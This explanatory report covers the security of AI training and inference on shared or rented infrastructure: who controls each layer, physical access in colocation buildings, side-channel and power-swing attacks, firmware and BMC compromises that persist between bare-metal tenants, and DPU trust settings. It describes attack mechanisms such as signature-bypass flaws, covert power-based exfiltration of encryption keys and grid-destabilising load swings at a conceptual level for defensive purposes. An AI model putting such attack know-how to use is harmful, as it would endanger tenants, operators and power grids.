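# Security of Sensitive AI Workloads in Colocation and Hybrid Cloud: Tenant Isolation and Data Sovereignty

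## Who controls what when AI workloads run on shared or rented infrastructure

An AI workload consists of training, adapting or running a model, together with the data that goes in and the results that come out. Many organisations run these workloads on systems they only partly control: their own servers in someone else's building, servers rented from a specialist company, or a mix of private machines and public cloud services. A tenant is a customer whose equipment or workloads share a building, server or network with those of other customers. Tenant isolation means the measures that stop one tenant from reading, changing or disrupting another's work. Data sovereignty concerns whose laws apply to the data and who controls it, wherever it is stored. Both depend on who controls each layer of the system, from the building's power supply up to the model and its data.

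### The arrangements and how common they are

In colocation, the tenant rents space, power, cooling and connectivity in a shared building and installs servers it owns or controls. In bare-metal rental, the operator also owns the server, and one tenant rents the whole machine, usually with full administrator rights. A GPU cloud, or "neocloud", is a company that mainly rents out servers and clusters built around GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Public cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing, storage and ready-made services on demand from a large shared pool; the largest providers are called hyperscalers. A hybrid cloud splits one workload, or one organisation's systems, across private infrastructure and at least one public cloud.

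The categories overlap. Many GPU clouds rent bare metal, and some of them are colocation tenants themselves.

How common each arrangement is depends heavily on what is counted. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an essay for the national security site Lawfare, put colocation at more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. The first figure matches a forecast in ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024) of 5,544 colocation sites out of 6,111 public data centers in 2025, or 90.7 percent. ABI Research counts facilities regardless of size, excludes those that companies run for themselves, and covers only six firms in its hyperscale total of 567.

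The "fifth" matches a different firm's estimate. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* attributes 48 percent of the world's data center capacity at the end of 2025 to hyperscale operators, 20 percent to other colocation and 32 percent to companies' own sites. Synergy also counts 1,360 large hyperscale data centers, more than twice ABI's number, so the 90 percent depends on which firm's list is used. The fifth is the sounder figure, but it understates how much computing happens in rented buildings, because slightly more than 40 percent of hyperscale capacity is also in leased facilities, which adds about another fifth of the world total. Some of those leases may cover entire buildings with no other tenants.

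Neither figure is specific to AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI chip computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Owners and users are often different companies. According to notes to Epoch AI's ownership data, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, and Microsoft rents some capacity from GPU clouds and then rents it to its own customers. Epoch AI also says that GPU clouds are most likely the largest group of owners after the hyperscalers. The biggest GPU cloud, CoreWeave, grew from 10 data centers with about 70 megawatts of active power at the end of 2023 to 43 data centers with over 850 megawatts two years later, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

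The shares differ again when organisations are counted. In Uptime Institute's *AI Training and Infrastructure Survey 2025* (2025), 53 percent of respondents who train models did most of that training in their own central data centers, 24 percent in colocation and 18 percent in the public cloud. For inference, which is running a finished model, Uptime Institute's *AI Infrastructure Survey* reports shares of 46, 34 and 14 percent. About a hundred people answered each question. All worked for companies that own or operate data centers, so the results probably understate cloud use. The surveys also had no separate category for bare metal or GPU clouds. Uptime Institute's *No single hosting model dominates AI training* (2026) described training as spread across several kinds of facility.

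Many companies use both their own facilities and outside ones, and for AI the split seems to depend on the kind of model. Custom models built on a company's own data almost all stay on its premises, according to Cisco, which has a commercial interest because it sells data center equipment. For standard functions such as threat detection, companies use ready-made models on hybrid infrastructure because that gets them running faster. Across all company IT, *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found 46 percent of workloads in third-party facilities and services and 44 percent in companies' own data centers, the first time in the survey's history that third parties held the larger share.

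### Up the stack

The lowest layer is the building, its power and its cooling, which in colocation belong to the building operator. A tenant of a GPU cloud may depend on a building operator it never deals with. For example, CoreWeave refers in its annual report to data centers "in which we are a tenant" and warns investors that a security breach at one of its data center providers could disrupt its service.

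An AI cluster has fast links that let GPUs exchange results, ordinary links to storage and the outside world, and usually a separate management network for the operator's staff. Many operators fit servers with a DPU (data processing unit), a network card with its own processor and operating system. The DPU can enforce rules about which machines may communicate. Because it runs separately from the server, even a tenant with full administrator rights on the server should be unable to change those rules. CoreWeave uses DPUs to enforce isolation between its tenants.

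A server's firmware is the built-in software that runs below the operating system, starts the hardware and controls its parts. The most powerful piece runs on the BMC (baseboard management controller), a small computer on the motherboard that works independently of the operating system. According to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, an administrator can use the BMC remotely to cut and restore power, install firmware and decide how the machine boots. Whoever controls the BMC therefore has some control over the operating system and everything that runs on it.

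A hypervisor is software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A container is a lighter package that holds a program and the files it needs, and it shares the core of the host's operating system with other containers on the same machine. CoreWeave runs its customers' containers on bare metal, without a hypervisor. This improves performance, but something else must then keep tenants separate, such as the DPU or a rule that gives each server to one tenant at a time.

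Orchestration software, most often Kubernetes or Slurm, assigns jobs to servers and restarts those jobs when hardware fails. An administrator of this layer can generally start and stop jobs and read their settings. The model and the data are in the layer above. A model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The model owner may be a company that is neither the tenant nor the operator.

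The table is based on published divisions of responsibility for cloud services and GPU clouds, and on what follows from who owns the hardware. Individual contracts vary. The last column lists the private side first.

| Layer | Colocation | Bare-metal rental | GPU cloud | Public cloud | Hybrid cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling | Building operator | Server operator or its landlord | GPU cloud operator or its landlord | Cloud operator or its landlord | Tenant or landlord; cloud operator |
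| Network | Tenant within its racks; building operator and carriers beyond | Server operator | GPU cloud operator; tenant sets some rules | Cloud operator; tenant sets access rules | Tenant; cloud operator; tenant configures the link |
| Server firmware and BMC | Tenant | Server operator, though tenant's rights may reach some firmware | GPU cloud operator | Cloud operator | Tenant; cloud operator |
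| Hypervisor | Tenant, if it uses one | Usually none, or tenant's own | GPU cloud operator, or none | Cloud operator | Tenant; cloud operator |
| Orchestration | Tenant | Tenant | Usually GPU cloud operator; tenant submits jobs | Tenant on rented virtual machines; cloud operator in managed services | Tenant; either party |
| Model | Tenant or model owner | Tenant or model owner | Tenant or model owner | Tenant or model owner; cloud operator for models it hosts as a service | As in the arrangement on each side |
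| Data | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant; operator runs the storage | Tenant; operator runs the storage | Tenant, with copies on both sides |

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud providers call this division of duties the shared responsibility model. The US National Security Agency's guidance sheet *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) sorts the duties by how much the customer buys. With infrastructure as a service (rented virtual servers, storage and networks), the provider secures the physical equipment and keeps customers apart, while the customer secures the operating system and applications and sets the network rules. With platform as a service, the provider also takes on the operating system and platform software, leaving the customer responsible for its own code and configuration. With software as a service, such as hosted email, the customer generally manages only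 settings, access rules and data. The customer remains responsible for its data in all of these models.

GPU clouds divide responsibility in much the same way. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for cloud companies that build on its hardware, makes the operator responsible for everything from the site's physical security up to orchestration. The tenant is responsible for its application software and for complying with the law. CoreWeave likewise leaves the data and application layers to the customer, along with legal and privacy requirements. It runs the storage systems, and the customer manages their contents, including retention and backups. CoreWeave says it limits employee access to customer data to "critical operations", so some employees can evidently still access that data.

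Tenants have few ways to check the layers that the operator controls. According to the NSA, customers "usually cannot perform any security testing of the underlying cloud infrastructure". They may test their own part of the cloud within the provider's terms of service and read any outside assessments the provider shares. The restriction is sensible because a realistic test of the barrier between two tenants is also an attack on the other tenant. But it leaves customers relying on certificates and contract terms for the layers that matter most to isolation.

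The model makes the tenant responsible for data that passes through systems someone else controls, such as the hypervisor and the BMC, but not for those systems themselves. If a firmware flaw exposes customer records, the operator has failed in its duty, yet the tenant still has to deal with its regulator and the people in those records. A contract can entitle the tenant to compensation, but this does not undo the exposure.

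The tenant may not hear about the flaw, either. The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, found that cloud providers do not disclose all the weaknesses they can fix without customer action. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would publish identifiers for critical weaknesses, but not for less severe ones. The think tank also warns that newer AI-focused clouds may lack the hyperscalers' mature security operations, and that organisations may put access to GPUs ahead of security because computing power is scarce. It offers no measurements for either point, so both are reasons to ask a provider questions but not evidence against any particular one.

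In colocation, the tenant can inspect its own servers down to the firmware, but the building operator controls the doors, cameras and cooling. The tenant can see only as much of those systems as its contract allows.

### What is at stake

Training data and model weights are the obvious targets. Prompts and outputs can be just as sensitive when staff paste contracts or medical notes into a model. A thief would also value checkpoints as highly as the weights, since they are copies of the model's state, saved during training so that a job can resume after a failure. Embeddings represent the meaning of documents as lists of numbers, which a system uses to find relevant passages for the model. Logs record prompts, outputs and machine activity.

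Encryption can protect all of these assets on disk and on the network. But ordinary processors compute on decrypted values, so each asset is unencrypted somewhere while the workload runs. The table shows where this usually happens.

| Asset | During training | During fine-tuning | During inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Server and GPU memory, sometimes caches on local disks | The same places; often a smaller and more confidential set | Absent, unless the model has memorised parts of it |
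| Prompts and outputs | Only where they serve as training examples | Only where they serve as training examples | Gateway that receives requests, server memory, GPU memory |
| Weights | GPU memory | GPU memory, both the original and the adapted values | GPU memory, for as long as the service runs |
| Checkpoints | Server memory while the job writes them, then storage if unencrypted | The same | Server memory when the service loads the saved model |
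| Embeddings | Seldom present as a separate store | Seldom present as a separate store | Memory of the search database, with the matching text |
| Logs | Monitoring systems; may contain samples of data | The same | Gateway and monitoring systems; may contain full prompts and answers |

GPU memory is a recurring concern because, as Guo and Tomlinson explain, accelerators keep training data, weights and gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) in fast memory close to the processor. During inference, the same memory holds the weights and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results from the conversation so far. Storage services can create further copies. CoreWeave's annual report describes a feature that caches stored objects directly on GPU servers to speed up access. A tenant that deletes a file from central storage also has to find out what happened to the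 cached copy.

Exposure can also last longer for inference than for training. A training run ends after days or months, while an inference service may keep the weights in memory on many servers for as long as the product is on sale, taking requests from strangers all day. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecast that worldwide spending on rented AI-optimised infrastructure would reach $23.3 billion for inference in 2026, compared with $19 billion for training.

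### Users, model owners and operators

When several parties have assets on one machine, protecting one party can expose another. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma", a term they take from an NVIDIA white paper on confidential computing. Users want to keep their applications and data private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms from theft and sabotage, and operators need to protect the data center from malicious code and attacks by their tenants.

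Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters. It licenses one from a vendor, rents servers from a GPU cloud and fine-tunes the model there on its patient records. The GPU cloud keeps those servers in a colocation building. The hospital is the tenant and user, the vendor is the model owner, and the servers and the building have separate operators.

If the hospital has full administrator rights on the rented servers, its staff can copy the vendor's weights. The vendor could insist on running the job and locking the hospital out, but then the vendor's staff could read the patient records. Both have to trust the GPU cloud operator, which controls the BMCs and the storage. The operator has given outsiders control of a powerful machine, so it has to consider what they, or an intruder with a stolen hospital password, might do to the firmware or to other tenants.

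Monitoring can bring these interests into direct conflict. A rival could send the finished model thousands of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' queries and the model's responses to detect this. In the hospital's case, such a log protects the vendor's investment but creates another copy of patients' details, and somebody has to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

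The fine-tuned weights pose a different problem because they derive from both the vendor's model and the hospital's records. Guo and Tomlinson note that it can be hard to prove that a model has not memorised sensitive information. The vendor may want the weights back when the licence ends, but the hospital may be unable to hand them over without risking a disclosure of patient data.

The building operator has no obvious place in the three-way scheme, and Guo and Tomlinson leave the building and its perimeter outside the scope of their draft. The operator needs no password for the servers and may have no contract with the hospital or the vendor, but its staff and contractors work in the building where the patient records and the weights are in use.

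## Physical access in colocation buildings

Many of the people inside a colocation building work for someone other than its operator. According to *Data Centre Security Guidance for Owners*, a small operator staff often shares the site with tenants' engineers and with contractors who guard, clean and maintain it. The UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued the guidance. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) replaced CPNI in 2023 and publishes much of the same advice.

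Most of that advice takes the form of questions. A trade-press report, DCD's *UK's NCSC and CPNI offer data center security guidance*, predicted that experienced operators would find the advice "high level and of little use". The questions are more useful to a tenant choosing a building, who may not know what to ask.

### From the perimeter to the rack

NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* recommends different defences against forced and covert entry. Defences against thieves and terrorists should delay them until guards arrive. Spies try to keep their entry from ever being discovered, so NPSA recommends placing barriers, access controls and detection as close to the asset as possible. For an AI tenant, that means putting them at the rack, where they also work against insiders, who are allowed through the gate.

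The operator normally secures the perimeter. Some cooling and ventilation ducts are wide enough for a person to crawl through, and NPSA recommends grilles or cages for them. Narrower ducts may need mesh, because an insider could use them to pass material out of a secure area and avoid a search. Cable chambers need locked and monitored covers, because an intruder there could cut a tenant's connections or try to tap them. Encryption protects the contents of tapped traffic, but the tenant also needs a second cable route into the building in case one is cut.

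Someone who gains control of the building management system, which runs the cooling, ventilation and fire equipment, could stop a tenant's work without going near its servers. NPSA asks owners whether this system connects to client networks and whether staff operate it from a secure area.

Strangers can legitimately come close to a tenant's racks in the data hall. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* makes operators responsible for the hall's security, while CPNI's *The data hall* tells customers that they are responsible for limiting access to their equipment, however secure the building is. The contract should therefore specify who watches the cameras, who holds the keys and who may enter in an emergency.

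A tenant that rents a whole hall can treat the door as a second perimeter and run an access system separate from the operator's. In a shared hall, CPNI suggests a cage around the racks, locks that record each opening, cameras inside the racks, and tamper-evident seals on racks and cables. It also advises tenants to keep their names off the equipment and to consider phone lockers and a register of permitted devices.

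An intruder in the aisle outside a locked cage could photograph equipment, trace cables or hide a listening device. They could pull out a drive, plug something into a port or connect to a BMC if they reached an open rack. An alarm on the rack door can bring guards during the intrusion, but a seal shows only that somebody has been there, and only if someone inspects it.

Disk encryption makes a stolen drive unreadable unless the thief also gets the key. It does little to protect a running server, which holds decrypted model weights in memory. Some processors encrypt memory too, but attacks that put a probe between the processor and its memory chips have defeated some of those protections.

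### The meet-me room

Carriers and other networks connect to one another in a meet-me room, and cables run from there to the tenants' racks. NPSA tells customers that this room is part of their boundary even though they do not control it. Traffic between networks there may be unencrypted, which makes the room attractive to an eavesdropper. Someone with access could also disconnect a tenant or plug its cable into the wrong equipment.

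In *Meet-me room risks for owners*, NPSA asks whether staff escort carriers and contractors, compare the access list with work permits, and check afterwards that the work matched the order. It also asks about searches on entry and exit, and whether a visitor's equipment fits the stated purpose of the visit. In *Meet-me room risks for users*, NPSA warns that tenants are unlikely to see the meet-me room's security and should get assurances under a confidentiality agreement before signing a colocation contract. A tenant that encrypts traffic before it leaves the rack depends less on those assurances.

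### Technicians, parts and disposal

Contract technicians need close access to do their jobs. The UK owners' guidance warns that tight deadlines create pressure to skip background checks, that contractors may stay for years with little or no re-screening, and that some work for competitors at the same time. It recommends giving contractors the same checks as employees. An escort can watch them work, but must know the hardware well enough to recognise a wrong part.

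Attackers may also have tampered with a part before it arrived. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes attackers altering hardware, cables, cooling or power equipment before installation to create a hidden way in. The report describes components made in China as especially risky but does not treat those made elsewhere as safe.

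A tenant can record the serial number of every part and compare the list with the rack after each visit. This catches missing parts and crude substitutions, but not a part altered at the factory or a copy with the right label. The UK guidance says that inspecting every piece of hardware or software deeply enough "is not feasible", so tenants depend heavily on their suppliers. Attestation, the signed evidence of which device and software are running, can detect some firmware changes but cannot be expected to reveal a transmitter hidden in a power cable.

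Failed drives also leave the building and may hold checkpoints or training data. Staff may not treat a warranty exchange as disposal. NPSA recommends searches at the exit and a secure destruction process with regular audits. A destruction certificate is most useful when it lists serial numbers that the tenant can match against its own inventory. Disk encryption is a second defence if a drive goes missing on the way.

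### The neighbouring tenant

Shah and Feldman argue that a Chinese company could compromise an American AI developer by renting space in the same building instead of hacking it. Chinese law can oblige that company to help the country's intelligence services. Renting a rack gives the company's staff a reason to visit regularly, and Shah and Feldman say these staff could "easily" get past keycard doors, cameras and access logs to plant surveillance equipment or swap components. Developers may have little choice of building because space is scarce, and landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are. Shah and Feldman see the greatest danger abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing heavily and American companies are also looking for space.

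Parts of this argument have independent support. The UK owners' guidance also says that China's National Intelligence Law allows agencies to compel organisations and individuals to work on their behalf. CPNI treats strangers near the racks as normal in shared halls.

But the essay documents no case of a tenant stealing from a neighbour or tampering with its equipment. Its only named case is a Chinese-owned data facility in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024 because they were worried about a nearby nuclear missile base, not about other tenants. The UK guidance describes no such case either. Its incidents are network intrusions at T-Mobile and the US Office of Personnel Management, a configuration error that took Meta's services offline, and a fire that destroyed a data center belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud.

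The lack of public cases is weak evidence that the risk is small, because a successful operation might never become public. It also means that nobody outside the intelligence services can say how often such operations happen, if they happen at all. The claim that a neighbour could "easily" defeat the controls is also an inference, and it must depend on the building. A short-term technician who has a key to the cage is a more direct threat than a neighbour.

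The largest training runs tend to occupy dedicated sites, so a leading model may be unlikely to be trained one rack away from a Chinese tenant. Shared halls are more likely to host inference, fine-tuning and the work of smaller developers, which can still involve valuable weights and confidential data.

Shah and Feldman advise companies that handle advanced AI systems abroad to find out who their neighbours are. This is sensible but incomplete, since tenants change and a GPU cloud may rent the neighbouring cage on behalf of customers the landlord does not know. A private hall would change who can walk past the rack, unlike separate servers, which a now-defunct US rule would have required for model weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a much stricter design that combines restricted physical access with one-way data links and fixed software. RAND accepts that these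 restrictions make the design unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### Signals that escape from the hardware

An attacker may not need to touch a server to steal data from it. A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it processes. An attacker who records these variations many times can work out a secret value by comparing them with the pattern each possible value should produce. Security researchers have long used this method, called a side-channel attack, to recover encryption keys.

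IAPS lists such attacks among the neglected threats to AI data centers and says today's AI hardware is "likely poorly defended" against them. The report draws on interviews and other input from 21 cyber and hardware security experts, so this assessment is informed opinion, not a test result. Few independent tests exist, partly because manufacturers keep their chip designs secret.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) measured emissions from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. An antenna a metre away, behind glass, picked up emissions that varied with the model's weights. To test whether an attacker could use them to recover a weight, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the model's inputs and seven of the eight weights that the GPU combined in one step. That left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. After two million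 recordings, the correct value ranked near the top of the candidates.

This is far from copying a model with about a billion weights, and Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak at a distance is not yet practical. It might become practical sooner for a fine-tuned version of a public model, because some fine-tuning methods change only a small set of weights. The team also improved an attack that places a probe directly over the chip, and tested it on a small NVIDIA computer running a tiny image-recognition network. In a colocation building, this attack would require access to the inside of the server. The team says metal shielding would stop the leak at a distance, but it would not stop an intruder who places a probe inside the shield.

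None of this establishes how well a rack of data center GPUs would resist such attacks. Many chips working at once would probably make the signals harder to separate. But an attacker may want only an encryption key, which is tiny compared with a model and might unlock a stored copy of the weights. Attackers can also target prompts. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) covers extracting prompts and outputs from models on edge devices, which are small computers outside data centers.

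Cables can also leak data through crosstalk, in which a wire picks up data from another wire running close by. NPSA notes that adding networks for cameras or door locks makes this more likely. It recommends running secure and insecure cables along separate routes, using shielded cable or optical fibre, and fitting filters between their power supplies. It also advises against wireless fire detectors, because an attacker could set one off to help with a second attack.

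### Shared power and cooling

Tenants in separate cages still share electricity and air. Operators often sell more power capacity than the building can deliver, since tenants rarely reach their maximum at the same time. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) showed how a malicious tenant could abuse this by raising its own load when its neighbours were drawing heavily. The attacker could estimate its neighbours' power use from the hot air that drifted over from their servers. *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) found similar clues to power use in the voltage of shared power lines, and *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found them in sound.

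These attacks are meant to cause an outage, not to steal data, but a competitor could use the same readings to learn when a neighbour's large training jobs start and stop.

Overheating is a related danger. Shao, Islam and Ren (2019) pointed out in *A First Look at Thermal Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* that a tenant can put batteries inside its servers and discharge them to produce extra heat while its metered power stays within the agreed limit. A power meter alone would not detect this, so operators also need temperature sensors near each tenant's racks. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021) found existing methods for spotting abnormal temperatures ineffective against such attacks. The simplest protection is spare capacity, which is expensive and which overselling uses up.

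### Bit2Watt and slower power swings

GPUs add a new problem because their power use can change extremely fast. In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) studied an attack in which a paying tenant with only ordinary user rights makes GPUs alternate between heavy and light work. They tested a purpose-written program and a version hidden inside language-model training. The hidden version gave the attacker less control but was harder to detect.

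The rapid swings can disturb the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to a local grid. At certain frequencies, the inverters amplify the disturbance. Ji and colleagues measured the effect on GPUs and a small test grid, but their most dramatic results come from simulations.

| Test | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six GPU models, tested individually | Real hardware | Up to 6,000 power swings a second, with a swing of 248 watts on an RTX 4090 |
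| 8-kilowatt test grid with six GPUs and about 40 percent solar supply | Real hardware, with simulated grid and solar sources | Voltage ripple inside the backup power unit rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent |
| 1-megawatt local grid with 1,000 GPUs and 90 percent of power from sources such as solar | Simulation | Current distortion reached 46.8 percent, against a recommended limit of 13 percent; oscillations grew instead of dying out |
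| European transmission network, with an initial disturbance to 2 percent of total load | Simulation | Cascading failures cut off about 81 percent of load |

The researchers did not attack a working data center. They measured a room with about 100 GPUs, but only to see how its power use responded to voltage changes. The 1,000-GPU simulation is a worst case because it assumes that every GPU switches at the same moment. Timing errors of about a ten-thousandth of a second would weaken an attack at 2,000 swings a second by roughly a fifth.

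The hardware test gives a further reason for caution. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation, although the backup power unit turned some of the disturbance into slower fluctuations that reached the supply side. Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Rented Oscillations* that a facility's power electronics largely absorb such fast signals, limiting their reach beyond the local system.

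Alexakis and colleagues think that slower swings, of up to about five a second, are a greater threat to the wider grid because they pass through this equipment. With permission, the team made several processor nodes on one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers vary their load once a second. The mains voltage in a laboratory about a kilometre away began to oscillate at the same rate, by 0.2 volts. The effect was small, but it shows that the signal can leave the building. To simulate a larger attack, the team measured the load of 20 servers drawing about 9 kilowatts, scaled it up to a gigawatt and fed it into a model of Saudi Arabia's grid.

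Swings in power demand may not require an attacker. In the team's model of a shared facility, three large, uncoordinated training jobs with similar rhythms made total demand swing by 29 percent of its average.

The proposed remedy is to slow or delay jobs slightly so that their peaks and troughs cancel out. In the test with real servers, this reduced swings in demand by 84 percent. A GPU cloud that schedules its customers' jobs could do the same. A colocation operator usually cannot, because the tenants run their own servers. It has to rely on contractual limits and on equipment such as the batteries, supercapacitors and filters that Ji and colleagues recommend. It also needs better sensors, because a typical rack power meter takes about one reading a second and cannot show thousands of swings in between.

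Changes in a server's power use can also leak information. Ji and colleagues encoded 50 test bits in a GPU's power use and recovered all of them with a nearby antenna at 100 bits a second. IAPS considers model weights unusually defensible because terabyte-sized files are hard to smuggle out unnoticed. At the rate Ji and colleagues achieved, one terabyte would take about 2,500 years to transmit, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds.

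## Servers that pass from one tenant to the next

When a bare-metal tenant leaves, the operator rents the same server to somebody else, whereas a colocation tenant takes its own servers away. The new bare-metal tenant might find data that the previous one left behind, or the previous tenant might have planted software that spies on the new one. Reinstalling the operating system does not rule out either risk, because it changes only what is on the system disk.

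### What a reinstall misses

Guo and Tomlinson count firmware tampering among the most serious threats to AI data centers. Tampered firmware in BMCs, network cards, GPUs and storage controllers can survive both a reinstall and a new disk. So can tampered boot firmware, which starts the server and follows the UEFI standard on modern machines. Attackers can hide malicious boot code on the disk's boot partition, where erasing the whole disk removes it, or in the motherboard's flash chip, where it survives the erasure.

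Such an attack requires full access to the server. Guo and Tomlinson point out that an attacker can get this by renting the server as bare metal.

A DPU keeps its own operating system on the card, so reinstalling the server's operating system does not replace it. Extra local disks may hold cached training data or checkpoints, and GPU memory may hold weights until something overwrites them or the power goes off.

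Researchers have studied BMCs for more than a decade but have published much less about GPU firmware. NVIDIA's recent data center GPUs check their firmware's signature before running it, which makes it harder to plant an altered version. However, Guo and Tomlinson warn that GPU hardware, firmware and drivers often are not monitored enough.

### How a BMC compromise persists

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, flash storage and user accounts. It runs on standby power, so it starts before the server and keeps running after the server shuts down. According to Moore's Black Hat security conference talk *Lights Out* (2026), anyone with the login that controls the server's power and firmware can also use its keyboard and screen and start it from a virtual USB drive. Some BMCs can read and write part of the server's memory without the operating system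 detecting it.

Operators normally reach the BMC through a dedicated port on a separate management network. On some servers, the BMC instead shares a port with the server's ordinary traffic, so it sits behind firewall rules that were probably written for the server. On some models an administrator can switch between the two arrangements with a command, so a network diagram may show a separation that no longer exists.

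An attacker can also reach the BMC from inside the server, through the internal channel it uses to exchange maintenance commands with the operating system. With some BMC software, including the open-source OpenBMC, anyone with full administrator rights on the server also gets administrator rights on the BMC through this channel, without a BMC password, and can then add accounts or change passwords. This is convenient for a company that owns the server, but in a bare-metal cloud the tenant has full administrator rights on the server. Moore says bare-metal providers disable the channel for this reason, though he does not say how many do.

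The BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are stored on a flash chip that a reinstall does not change. Updating the firmware may not remove malicious code either, because the BMC often installs the update and reports which version is running. iLOBleed, malicious software found in 2021 on HPE's BMCs, faked the firmware upgrade and stayed in place. Moore also describes a 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-65221, that lets an attacker plant code through a configuration backup. The code runs each time the BMC starts, and a reset does not remove it. An operator therefore has to replace the stored settings as well as the firmware.

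Eclypsium's 2019 Cloudborne research showed that changes to the firmware of a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) could persist from one tenant to the next. The security company rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware and added a BMC account. It then returned the server and later rented the same one again. IBM's clean-up had removed the account but left the altered firmware. IBM responded by reflashing BMCs between customers. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* places the demonstration in a series of BMC findings that led to the first officially confirmed attacks.

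### Flaws in AMI and Supermicro firmware

Those attacks used CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI supplies to many server makers. MegaRAC accepted some requests without a login if they appeared to come from the server itself, and an outsider could fake that origin. According to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*, AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Eclypsium, which discovered it, says an attacker could alter firmware, install malware, force a server to restart endlessly or damage it with excessive voltage.

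AMI released a fix when the flaw became public in March 2025, but each server maker then had to add it to its own firmware. On June 25, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities with evidence of active exploitation. It was the first BMC flaw on that list. Federal agencies had until July 16 to fix it or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. CISA did not identify the attackers or victims, so the listing does not show whether the attacks affected any GPU cloud.

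The Supermicro flaws are in the check that should stop a BMC from installing altered firmware. Each firmware file contained the list of parts that its signature covered. An attacker could replace one part, keep the genuine copy elsewhere in the file and point the list to that copy, so the signature still matched.

Supermicro released its first fix in January 2025. In *Broken Trust*, a post for the security firm Binarly, Ivanov (2025) showed how to bypass that fix (CVE-2025-7937) and described a similar flaw in another product (CVE-2025-6198). The next fixes also failed. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) examined the January 2026 patches and concluded that they worked, but was concerned that Supermicro had not changed its signing keys. Ivanov was also concerned that on one motherboard the new checks ran where an attacker with full control of the BMC might bypass them.

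The Hacker News (2025) lists medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 for the two 2025 flaws. In September 2025, CISA found no known exploitation but rated the technical impact as "total", according to GCVE (2025) and MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025). The scores are moderate partly because an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC. A bare-metal tenant may already have that access if the operator has left the internal channel open, so the scores can understate the risk in a GPU cloud.

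### New findings in 2026

Moore's team used language models to help analyse 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 flaws, nine of them critical. Most require a valid login, but some let an attacker in without one. In a sample of about 130,000 management devices on corporate networks, including the new flaws raised the share that an attacker could easily take over without a password from 8.3 percent to 29.2 percent. The sample was not specific to GPU clouds, but it shows the risk of treating a private management network as safe simply because outsiders cannot reach it.

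Some of the flaws are in OpenBMC, which Moore says hyperscalers and NVIDIA also use. In September, his company, runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC in a post by todb (2026), also titled *Lights Out*.

In October, Harper (2026) reported in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* that a serious boot firmware flaw, CVE-2026-97631, affects EDK2, shared code that nearly all major server makers use. An attacker could run malicious code while a server starts, but only if the server has certain network-boot settings. The attacker would also have to act within a brief period and tailor the attack to the hardware. Patches were available or on the way. Operators often reinstall rented servers over the network, so they should check whether their settings are affected.

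### The DPU's two trust modes

A setting on NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs determines whether a tenant can tamper with the network rules that the cards enforce. According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the cards ship in a mode that lets the server's administrator update their firmware and change how they operate. This default makes sense when the same staff run the server and the card. But *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) points out that in a bare-metal cloud, the administrator is often the tenant whom the card is supposed to restrict.

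In zero-trust mode, the operator manages the card through its own processor or BMC, and can do the following:

- disable RShim, a direct link between the server and the card's processor;
- restrict firmware installation from the server;
- stop the server from claiming ownership of the card's network port;
- deny access to the card's hardware counters;
- block its tracing function, which is used for debugging.

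The operator can apply these restrictions separately, so zero-trust mode does not guarantee that all five are in force. Disabling RShim also requires a power cycle, according to *mlxprivhost*, NVIDIA's manual for the tool that sets the restrictions. If the operator changes the setting without a power cycle, the link may stay open.

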